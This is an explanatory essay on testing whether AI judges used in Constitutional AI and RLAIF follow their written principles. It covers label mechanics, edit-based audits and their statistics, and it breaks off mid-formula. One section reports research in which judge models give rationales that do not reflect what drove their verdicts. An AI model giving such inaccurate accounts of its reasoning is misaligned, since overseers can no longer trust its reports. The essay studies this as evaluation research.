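# Do AI judges follow the written principles they are given? Testing the sensitivity of AI feedback to constitutional wording

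## How a written principle becomes a preference label

To train an AI assistant, developers need a way to show it which answers are better. For some years they mostly paid people to compare answers. Since 2022 they have also used a second AI model, called a judge (some papers call it a feedback model), to compare answers by applying a written list of principles, called a constitution. The judge records which answer in each pair is better, and developers train the assistant on many thousands of these records, called preference labels. The method assumes that the labels depend on the content of the principles, and researchers can test that assumption.

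Under one principle in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Anthropic introduced the method, the judge should pick the less harmful response but "try to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The researchers used such wording because assistants that they trained for too long became harsh with users or padded their answers with stock reassurance. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage this seemed to help, though the researchers offered that as an impression, not a measurement.

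Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi. Response A declines in two sentences and gives the reason. Response B also declines, then adds a paragraph on respecting other people and an offer of emotional support. The judge, told to avoid preachy responses, picks A. When the instruction is reversed to ask for the preachier response, the judge still picks A. The two instructions call for opposite labels on this pair, so at least one of the labels does not follow from the text. The first run alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem.

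The judge's output reveals little about what went wrong. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, point out that a judge returns a verdict and sometimes a rationale, but keeps no separate record of the smaller decisions behind the verdict. Calling the judge again only produces another verdict. Researchers therefore edit the principle and check whether the label changes.

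Whether the judge follows the text also matters politically when members of the public write the constitution, as in Collective Constitutional AI. On Coyne's (2026) account in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the judge's role there is to extend the judgments of a representative body to individual outputs. If the labels would have been the same under any text, they don't reflect that body's judgment.

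### The feedback stage of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI has two training stages. In the first, the assistant criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of the principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Only the second stage uses a judge. It works like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way of training on people's comparisons, except that the judge supplies the harmlessness labels. In the 2022 work, people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

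Bai and colleagues started with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the rest. The assistant wrote two responses to each prompt. The researchers' software then drew one principle at random from a list of 16 and assembled a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, the principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". A few worked examples in the same format, each with its own principle, preceded the question.

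A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers can read off the judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) without having it write a reply. They then rescale the two probabilities to add up to one. For example, if the model gives 0.45 to (A) and 0.15 to (B), the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Researchers call this a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. Soft labels gave much better results in the 2022 experiments. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 75% are right about 75% of the time.

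They also tried having the judge reason in writing before answering. The judge usually stated its choice in that reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. Such choices affect what counts as a change in a label. After an edit to the principle, an unrestricted soft label can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing which response is preferred, while a label limited to the narrow range can reverse the preference by moving only from 0.6 to 0.4.

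The labels are then used to train a preference model, a separate model that gives each response a numerical score. Bai and colleagues trained theirs on the judge's 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Finally, the assistant answers more prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers more often.

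*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which used a later version of the same pipeline, describes a preference model that scores each response separately, from the question and the response alone. Its input contains no principle, so a principle's wording can influence the model only through the labels. When software draws from 16 principles at random, each one is used for roughly 11,400 of the 182,831 comparisons. Even if the judge followed every principle perfectly, editing one could therefore affect only about a sixteenth of the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues mixed the principles because doing so gave them a more robust preference model than using one principle throughout.

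Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) does not require a constitution. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2 ordinary rating instructions and used its labels for training. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to a baseline model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless with AI feedback and 76% with human feedback. The researchers also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. These results help explain the appeal of AI labels, but they do not show that the labels followed the instructions. A judge that ignored its prompt but had sensible default preferences might have done equally well. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the method replaces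 a human's probability of preferring a response with an AI's, and a key question is how the AI's bias affects later training. Many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

### From labels to scores

A label concerns two responses, but the preference model has to score one at a time. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

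Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and the left-hand side is the probability that A wins the comparison. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by one point, and about 0.88 when A leads by two.

Training uses the formula in reverse. It starts from the labels and adjusts the preference model until the probabilities implied by its scores match them as closely as possible. A soft label of 0.75 for A moves the model towards scoring A about 1.1 points above B, while a label of 0.6 moves it towards a lead of only 0.4. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) notes that researchers often use the resulting training objective without mentioning the Bradley-Terry model behind it. In the wifi example, if the judge returns 0.75 for A under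 both the original principle and its reversal, both versions train the preference model towards the same lead for A.

The formula rests on some strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them, including that a single number captures everything that makes a response better, that preferences are never circular, and that it makes no difference who did the labelling. It adds that real data often violate them. The first is especially hard to meet with a constitution, because its principles can favour different responses. Response A might win under the principle against preachiness but lose under another from the same list, which asks for the response that is "more ethical and moral". The preference model gives each response a single score, which will be some compromise between the two results.

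### Three kinds of judging

Few studies measure how many labels change after an edit to the constitution. Much of the evidence comes from judges doing related tasks, and the literature uses "judge" broadly. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the term to include models that return a score, a category, a ranking or a preference.

In Constitutional AI, the judge chooses between two responses under a principle. In rubric grading, the judge marks a single response against stated criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges of an AI dental coach, notes that developers now use rubric grading with expert-written criteria in health settings. A judge can apply the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion at a time as its main method because of the halo effect, in which a good or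 bad general impression influences marks that should be separate. The remaining task is content classification, in which the judge receives a policy and assigns a piece of text to one of its categories, such as permitted or forbidden.

All of these tasks require a model to read one text and apply it to another. If a judge cannot apply a plainly worded criterion when grading a single response, there is reason to doubt that it would apply the same criterion when choosing between two. Success at grading is weaker evidence of success at comparison, because a grader can pass or fail both responses, while a comparison usually has to favour one. Where the principle gives no reason to favour either response, something other than the principle will determine the choice. Comparisons are also open to position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *Screening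 LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* avoids this by scoring every response in its own prompt, while Lee and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Scores can also change without changing the label, since a stricter criterion may take a point off both responses and leave the same winner.

Lyu and Rahmani's study gives some idea of how much the form of the task can affect the labels. They used the same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in two ways. In the first, it answered narrow questions about prompts and responses, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions or whether a response was a refusal. Eight fixed rules turned these answers into a verdict on each response, such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and a fixed ranking of verdicts decided which response won. In the second, the model read one-sentence descriptions of the rules and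 gave the verdict itself. Both methods produced a label for 443 pairs. The labels agreed on 350 pairs and were opposite on 93 (about 21%).

This comparison was imperfect because the rule-based method selected the pairs, the direct judge did not see the detailed definitions behind the narrow questions, and nobody established which labels were correct. It still suggests some caution about applying figures from one task to another. Results from rubric grading or content classification are reasonable evidence about whether a judge can use a written standard, but they are a poor estimate of how often preference labels would change if someone edited a constitution.

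### What the judge prefers before it reads the principle

If the prompt contains no principle and asks only which response is better, the judge still returns probabilities for A and B, and they are rarely exactly equal. The label it gives then is its default label.

Defaults come partly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of human writing. That writing is full of advice, complaint, praise and moral argument, from which the model picks up associations about what counts as rude, dangerous or kind. Kundu and colleagues saw this as a potentially huge problem for their own experiment, in which the constitution was little more than an instruction to do what is best for humanity. They presumed that the AI's interpretation of that instruction depended in some complex way on the pretraining data, and expected it to be culture-bound and to vary with language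 and era. Coyne likewise describes the judge as drawing the meaning of a principle's words from pretraining data. Even an obedient judge that tries to avoid preachy responses needs some idea of what preachiness is, which the principle does not supply.

Bai and colleagues mostly used a judge that had only been pretrained, but a judge already trained to be a good assistant has also learned from other people's preferences. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 models of several sizes explicit criteria for choosing between responses. The models were consistently less accurate when the criterion favoured the less popular response. The study infers that alignment training had taught the models popular preferences. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical examination of AI judges, cites a similar problem in the grading of generated text,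 where models often apply their own understanding of a criterion such as fluency even when the prompt defines it.

Some of a judge's default preferences have little to do with values. Besides position bias, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes how judges tend to favour text they generated themselves. Later work connects this tendency with how familiar the text is to the model.

A judge's default is hard to measure because every prompt contains some instruction. The closest Lee and colleagues come is a "Base" prompt in which they essentially ask which response is better. They compared it with a "Detailed" prompt resembling the instructions given to human raters, and found that the extra detail improved agreement with human labels only on some tasks. On the others, PaLM 2 may have ignored the details or may already have been judging much as they required, and the rate of agreement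 with humans cannot show which. The worked examples in Bai and colleagues' prompts add another difficulty, because each one shows a principle being applied. If a researcher deletes the principle from the question but keeps the examples, they will still influence the default being measured.

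## How to test whether a judge responds to its principles

Researchers who edit a principle to see whether the label changes are carrying out a counterfactual audit, which has six steps:

1. Fix the judge model, its settings, the pair of responses and every part of the prompt except the principle.
2. Label the pair without a principle to record the default label.
3. Add the original principle and label the pair again.
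4. Make one edit to the principle and label the pair again.
5. Repeat each of these runs with the two responses in the opposite order.
6. Run the unedited prompt a second time and record whether the label changes anyway.

The researchers then repeat these steps on many pairs. In step 5, they need to track which response each label refers to, because "A" refers to a different response once the order changes. If the judge gives the short refusal a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its combined soft label averages to 0.65. With hard labels, researchers can count a win only when the same response wins in both orders and record the other pairs as unresolved.

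*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) shows how to combine edits to the instructions with swaps in answer order. Its five judges compared each pair of answers in both orders under three versions of the instructions, which makes six conditions and 30 judgments per pair. One version called for the better response, another made any material error grounds for rejection, and the third required the judge to check the evidence before choosing. None of these versions reverses the meaning of another, so the design does not test whether a judge obeys a principle.

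### Five edits to one principle

In the earlier pair of answers about the neighbour's wifi, A declines briefly, while B adds a lecture and an offer of emotional support. A correct reading of the principle "Choose the response that is less preachy" requires the label A, so A is the principle-implied label. The pair is an agreement pair if the judge's default label is also A, and a conflict pair if the default is B.

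| Edit | What the judge receives | Label from a judge that follows the text |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Prefer whichever response lectures the user less." | A |
| Swap | "Choose the response that offers more emotional support." | B |
| Reversal | "Choose the response that is more preachy." | B |
| Deletion | No principle, only the question of which response is better | The default label, A |
| Placebo | "Choose the response that converts units of measurement correctly." | The default label, A |

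A paraphrase rewords the principle but keeps its meaning, so the judge's label should not change. How far the rewording may go is disputed. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used only typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They argue that rewriting whole sentences in effect creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own reliability check. That rule is sensible for someone who plans to keep using one fixed prompt, but it seems too narrow for a constitution, whose writers would expect a fair rewording to leave the labels unchanged. An audit can include both small edits and full rewrites and report the results separately.

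A swap replaces the original principle with a different one. It is informative only when the two principles favour different responses, as they do here.

A reversal keeps the principle's subject but requires the opposite. It is the most informative of the five edits because the judge's default can match only one of the two versions, so the judge must depart from its default to label both correctly.

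Deleting the principle is a weaker test. In the wifi example, the label stays at A after deletion whether the judge had followed the principle or never used it. Deletion therefore cannot distinguish neglect, where the judge keeps its default label although the principle requires the other one, from redundancy, where the principle requires the label the judge would have given anyway.

The placebo is a principle about something that neither response contains. It is needed because deleting a principle also shortens the prompt and changes its format, and either change might affect the label. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts explained the task properly, some described the wrong task, some contained an irrelevant sentence (one was about boiling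 bonito flakes for stock), and some had no added text. Given a few labelled examples, the models learned as fast with the irrelevant sentences as with the proper instructions, and generally did far worse with no added text. A researcher who had compared only the proper instructions with no added text would have concluded that the models were following the instructions. These models are long out of date, but the reason for including a placebo still applies.

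### Where the method comes from

Most of these edits have precedents in tests of earlier language software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that borrows from metamorphic testing in software engineering. The tester needs to know only how two outputs should relate, not the correct output for either input. In an invariance test, an edit should leave the output unchanged. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not affect whether a program classifies the tweet as positive or negative. Google's commercial classifier failed this test in 20.8% of cases. In a directional expectation test, an edit should move the output a particular way. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should not make a classifier rate a tweet as more positive, but adding phrases of this kind noticeably raised the same classifier's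 positive score in 34.6% of cases.

In CheckList's terms, a paraphrase test is an invariance test and a reversal test is a directional one. The main difference is that CheckList edits the text to be classified, while a principle audit edits the instruction. Neither test needs correct answers. This helps a lot with constitutions, because people often disagree about which response is better overall, and the audit only requires them to agree on which one is preachier.

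In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts change the correct answers to test questions by making small edits, such as rewriting a few phrases of a hostile film review to make it favourable. A model got credit for a set of versions only if it answered all of them correctly. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues also noted that such tests have only "negative predictive power", a limit that applies to principle audits too. Failure shows that a model lacks the ability, but success on a few edits does not confirm that the model has it.

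The deletion test comes from experiments that hide part of the input. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) covers ten datasets meant to test whether a model can compare two sentences. On six of them, a classifier that saw only one of the sentences clearly beat always guessing the most common answer, so a high score on those datasets was poor evidence that a model had compared the two sentences. Similarly, if a judge's default labels already match most of the labels that the principle implies for a test set, a high score on that set is poor evidence that the judge used the principle.

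In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to rubric grading. They trained a small classifier to predict a judge's pass or fail marks on medical answers from the criterion alone, with the answer hidden. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This could mean that the judge paid little attention to the answers, but even a careful judge's marks would be partly predictable from the criteria, because demanding criteria produce more fails whoever does the grading. To address this, Bagaria and colleagues added tests in which they edited the answers and the criteria.

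### Counting the changes

Let $y_i(p)$ be the judge's label for pair $i$ under principle $p$, combined over both response orders. Let $p'$ be the edited principle and $t_i$ the label that $p'$ requires. The directed flip rate is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i(p) \neq t_i \ \text{ and } \ y_i(p') = t_i\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the label changes to the one the edited principle requires, and 0 otherwise. The $n$ pairs should include only those for which the original and edited principles require different labels. For a reversal, a directed flip means the judge gave the correct label under both versions of the principle, which is the standard Gardner and colleagues used.

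The direction of a change matters because labels can also change the wrong way. In one test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge two answers, one written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in 186 of 493 pairs, and did the opposite in 88. Counting every difference as a success would have raised the success rate from 38% to 56%.

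For a paraphrase $\tilde{p}$, stability is the share of labels that stay the same:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i(\tilde{p}) = y_i(p)\,\right]$$

High stability alone is weak evidence that a judge follows its principles, since a judge that ignores all of them can score 100%. A judge that follows the text should have both high stability and a high directed flip rate.

The last measure allows for labels that would have changed without any edit:

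$$E = F_{\text{edit}} - F_{\text{rerun}}$$

Here $F_{\text{edit}}$ is the share of labels that change, in either direction, after the edit, and $F_{\text{rerun}}$ is the share that change when the unedited prompt runs again.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show why the subtraction is necessary in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They took judges that grade single responses on a numbered scale and reversed only the numbering, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent". Once the scores were converted back, a judge that followed the descriptions should have given the same grades. On a benchmark of summaries, Gemma-4-31B did so 80.8% of the time and gpt-5.4 81.9%, which makes them look equally dependable. But when nothing was changed, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own grades 97.7% of the time and gpt-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the numbering therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for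 Gemma-4-31B and about 4 for gpt-5.4. A large excess over a judge's ordinary inconsistency is a fault in this experiment, because the numbering should not matter, but it is what a good judge should produce when an edit reverses the meaning of a principle.

If soft labels are available, researchers can also report the average shift in probability, which picks up movements too small to change the winner.

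### What 22 flips in 100 can show

Suppose researchers reverse a principle on 100 pairs. The label changes on 22 pairs, all in the required direction. When they rerun the original prompt, six labels change. The directed flip rate is 22%, the rerun rate is 6%, and the excess is 16 percentage points.

They can use an exact McNemar test to check whether chance could explain the gap, as *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) does when comparing versions of a rubric. The test uses only the pairs whose label changed in one condition but not the other, here the reversal or the rerun. If a reversal had no more effect than a rerun, these pairs should split about evenly between the two. The totals don't show how many pairs changed both times, but chance is an unlikely explanation either way. With no overlap, the split is 22 to 6, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the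 time. If all six pairs that changed on the rerun also changed after the reversal, the split is 16 to 0 and the probability falls to about 0.003%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the excess, assuming no overlap, runs from 6 to 26 percentage points.

The reversed wording changed some of the labels. The rerun also shows that the judge was not choosing at random. A random judge would make about 25 correct flips in 100, slightly more than this one made, but it would also make about 25 wrong flips, and about half its labels would change on a rerun.

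The 16% rate does not mean that the principle determines 16% of the judge's labels, because random variation can hide a real response to the edit as well as imitate one. Kim and colleagues likewise warn against reading their own difference as a causal breakdown. The rate also applies only to these 100 pairs. A training set will contain a different mixture, probably with many more pairs to which the principle is barely relevant.

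The other 78 labels did not change when the principle was reversed. If the original principle clearly favours one response in each pair, and the reversed principle clearly favours the other, the judge was wrong under at least one version on all 78. Redundancy cannot explain these failures, because the judge's default cannot agree with both versions. Where both labels also match the default, the result is neglect. The number of failures depends heavily on whether the principle clearly favours one response in each pair. If independent readers decide that it favours neither response on 30 of the pairs, and all 22 flips fall among the other 70, the directed flip rate is 31% and only 48 failures need explaining.

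A result of no excess would also need careful interpretation, because a test with 100 pairs could easily miss a small real effect. Webson and Pavlick made this point about their own null results, and based their argument on how small the differences were rather than on a lack of statistical significance.

### What else can move a label or hold it still

Response order is the best-known confound. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined a judge's consistency as the share of cases in which it gives the same result when the two answers are swapped. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order produced inconsistent judgments on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

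Rerunning a judge with the responses in the same order will not reveal position bias. A judge that always picks the first response will give the same label on every run and after any edit to the principle, so it will appear to have a strong preference based on content. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a milder version of this among the 21 judges it tested. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave consistent answers more than 95% of the time on repeated runs, yet had some of the strongest position biases. Qwen 3 8B chose its favoured position in about 69% of comparisons, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost exactly even, so correcting for position will make very little difference for some recent judges.

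Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that this reduces random variation in verdicts but doesn't eliminate it. Yagubyan also had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the normal temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair, but about a third of the pairs never produced a dissenting verdict, and a few split almost evenly. The rerun baseline should therefore use the same pairs as the edits, because a baseline from easier pairs would exaggerate the effect of the edits. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run majority. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so most audits may need fewer runs, but a single rerun per pair is clearly a rough measure.

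A principle does not apply to some pairs, such as two answers that are equally free of preaching. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) let a model vote "not applicable" as well as A or B. They call the share of pairs that receive an A or a B the principle's coverage. An audit can similarly report flip rates only for covered pairs. People should decide which pairs are covered, rather than a single model, because different models agreed about applicability only 83% of the time. They should preferably decide before they see the judge's labels, so that they are not tempted to call the principle inapplicable wherever the judge failed.

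The remaining confound is a badly written reversal. "You need not avoid preachy responses" only lifts the requirement to avoid them, so a judge that falls back on its default hasn't violated the principle. Principles with several parts are harder to reverse. The one from Bai and colleagues asks for the less harmful response and also warns against preachiness. Reversing all of it would tell the judge to choose the more harmful response, and a judge with safety training might not follow that instruction even if it interpreted it correctly. Reversing only the part about preachiness, on a pair where both responses are equally harmless, avoids this problem.

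This confound may affect the closest published example of a reversal test. Bagaria and colleagues took 1,000 medical conversations, had the model Mistral-7B reverse one grading criterion for each, and checked the results by hand. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then graded the same answers under both versions. Its mark changed as required for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of answers written by LLaMA. Among the Gemma answers, 82.4% failed under both versions and 0.8% passed under both. A judge that ignores the criterion and tends to fail these answers would produce this pattern, but so would some imperfect reversals. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "names the correct starting dose" and "names a wrong starting dose", and the judge is right both times. The study also sampled its models at a temperature of 1.0 and reported no rerun of the original criteria. The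 low flip rates are a good reason to distrust this small judge, but they do not measure how much of the failure came from ignoring the criterion.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write such edits by hand. They argue that automating an edit that changes the correct answer usually requires a model that can already do the task being tested. They estimate that 1,000 examples take about a person-week, which is a manageable amount of work for a constitution of a few dozen principles.

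### Why the judge's explanation is not enough

Reading a judge's explanations would take much less work than these tests, but explanations don't reliably show whether a principle affected the choice. A judge can write that it chose response A because B was preachy, whether or not preachiness had anything to do with the choice.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied how a judge's explanations change when the evidence stays the same. Five small open models each compared two summaries of a document, gave a verdict and explained it. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little. The researchers varied the labels attached to the summaries. In the "Blind" condition, the summaries had no labels. In "Truth", the labels correctly stated whether a summary came from a language model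 or an older extractive program. In "Flip", these labels were swapped, and in "Placebo", they were replaced with official-looking badges that carried no information. In "Reveal-After", the judge gave a verdict under the false labels and then saw the true ones.

When judges reached the same verdict with and without labels, they justified it in largely different words. Their explanations differed by roughly 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a fair share of the explanations given with labels also leaned towards whatever the labels suggested. Under the ordinary prompt, revealing the true labels changed the judges' verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries were the same.

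In the wifi example, a judge that prefers short refusals could describe A as less preachy under the original principle, and as treating the user as an adult under a principle about respect. Each explanation would cite the right principle and sound reasonable, but the label would have been A regardless. We would expect such explanations both from a judge that follows its principles and from one that rationalises, so they provide little evidence either way.

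The study covers only summaries and small models, reports no confidence intervals, and depends on an automatic measure of how much two explanations differ. Its labels were also distractions that a good judge should ignore, whereas a judge should use the principles it is given. The study therefore shows that explanations can vary independently of verdicts, but it does not measure how often judges cite a principle that did not affect their verdicts.

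Tapwal and colleagues found a partial remedy. They made the judge write down its evidence under each criterion, with quotations, before scoring anything, and barred it from changing those notes afterwards. The rate of verdict changes after the reveal fell to between 5% and 22%. Telling the judge to reason through the criteria before deciding barely helped, and the rate was still 76% to 82%. The written reasoning looked more principled in both cases, so an experiment that altered the labels was needed to find out which version had made the verdicts more stable.

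## The view that the judge's own preferences decide the label

The most pessimistic explanation for labels that barely change when the principles are reworded is that the judge already has a general sense of what a good answer looks like, and a short instruction shifts it only slightly. That sense comes from pretraining and from later training on people's comparisons, which reward the same broad qualities across many subjects. A principle is a sentence or two in a prompt and doesn't change what the model has learned.

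A judge's general sense of quality may include features that have little to do with how good an answer is. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the labels in five public sets of judged answers using only surface features such as length. Their predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in one widely used set. If the comparisons used in training are similar, a model can learn to favour surface features along with substance.

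A simple formula shows what this view predicts:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = d + s$$

Here $d$ is the judge's default lean towards response A, and $s$ is the shift that the principle adds. If the judge would give A a probability of 90% with no principle, $d$ is about 2.2. A principle that shifts the judge one unit towards B lowers the probability to 77%, so the label is still A. If the judge had started at 60%, the same shift would have lowered the probability to 36% and changed the label to B. On this view $s$ is usually small, so editing a principle changes labels mainly where the judge was close to undecided.

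### What extra instruction gained

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, using models that are now well out of date. They took eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness, and gave the judges increasingly detailed instructions. With the shortest prompt, the judges rated the quality of the response from 1 to 5. A longer prompt named the criterion, and the longest also defined it and described what earned each score.

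They compared these prompts with a measure that involves no instruction at all. Perplexity is how unpredictable a model finds a piece of text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

The text has $N$ pieces, roughly words, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave piece $i$ given the pieces before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Low perplexity means that the text is familiar to the model. If perplexity matched human ratings as well as a prompted judge did, the prompt could hardly be contributing much.

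The table shows how closely each set of scores matched the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none.

| Judge | Perplexity only | General quality | Criterion named | Criterion defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not measured | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
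| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion slightly improved how well GPT-4 Turbo's scores matched people's, but defining it added only 0.001 to the correlation. The judge apparently had its own interpretation of words like "coherence". In a constitution, the word "preachy" might therefore affect the labels more than any sentence written to explain it. Perplexity did best on criteria about writing quality, where its average correlation was 0.51, against 0.44 for prompted judges. It was nearly useless for judging whether a reply was grounded in the facts supplied, with correlations between 0.007 and 0.108.

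The definitions helped more when a criterion differed from ordinary ideas of good writing. On one set of stories, with criteria such as relatedness, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the general prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with its definition. For harmlessness it rose from 0.486 to 0.749 and then 0.928, which would matter a great deal for constitutions. However, perplexity had a correlation of 1.000 with the same harmlessness ratings. A real relationship is very unlikely to be that strong, so the result probably reflects a very small number of examples, and I would not put much weight on any of the harmlessness figures.

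These correlations also do not show how many scores changed, and Lee and colleagues' comparison of prompts does not show how many preference labels changed. For summaries, their Detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality for PaLM 2, while their Base prompt did not. With the Detailed prompt, agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.4% for summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% for harmlessness, but fell from 67.8% to 67.6% for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues suggested that helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to grasp and so need less explanation. PaLM 2 had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, so its default preferences must have come from earlier training.

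The two agreement rates for summaries could come from sets of labels that differ on as few as 1.3% of pairs or as many as 46.5%, depending on whether the judge disagreed with people on the same pairs under both prompts. Lee and colleagues also trained one summariser on labels from the Base prompt and another on labels from the Detailed prompt with written reasoning added. The second set of labels agreed with human labels only 1.9 percentage points more often, but people preferred the summaries from the model trained on it 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. The added reasoning, rather than the definitions, may explain this preference, but the result is a reason not to treat similar agreement rates as evidence of similar labels.

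### Taking the criteria away from recent judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, comparing judges' choices with and without criteria. Eight recent models, two each from the GPT-5.6, Claude 5, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3 families, each answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymised answers to each question. In the main experiment, the judges also scored each answer for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. For a random 100 questions, they ranked the same answers again by overall quality alone, without the criteria.

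The rankings with and without criteria agreed on 91.5% of pairs. Each ranking of eight answers contains 28 pairs, so removing the criteria typically reversed only two or three. The same answer ranked first in both 87.1% of the time. The full order was identical in only 16.1% of cases, but Ansari and colleagues found that most changes were among answers already close in quality. The formula predicts this pattern when $s$ is small.

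The experiment was a weak test, however. The instructions told judges that their rankings did not have to follow their scores, so a judge could ignore the criteria when ranking and still obey the instructions. The answers also varied widely in quality. Claude Opus 5's answers had an average rank of 1.89 out of 8, while the two Qwen models' averaged 6.52 and 6.99, and no sensible set of medical criteria would reverse many of those comparisons. Ansari and colleagues also do not report rerunning an unchanged prompt, so some of the 8.5% of pairs that changed may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

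### One impression behind several scores

If a judge relies on a general impression, this should show when it has to score several criteria separately. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single reply, the judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then considered how much each criterion should count and gave an overall verdict.

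The researchers then measured how well the five scores predicted the verdict, which they call schematic adherence. They fitted an equation to all of a judge's verdicts:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight that the fitting procedure gives to that criterion. The error $\epsilon_i$ is whatever the scores fail to predict. A second version of the equation adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the better of the two results for

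$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

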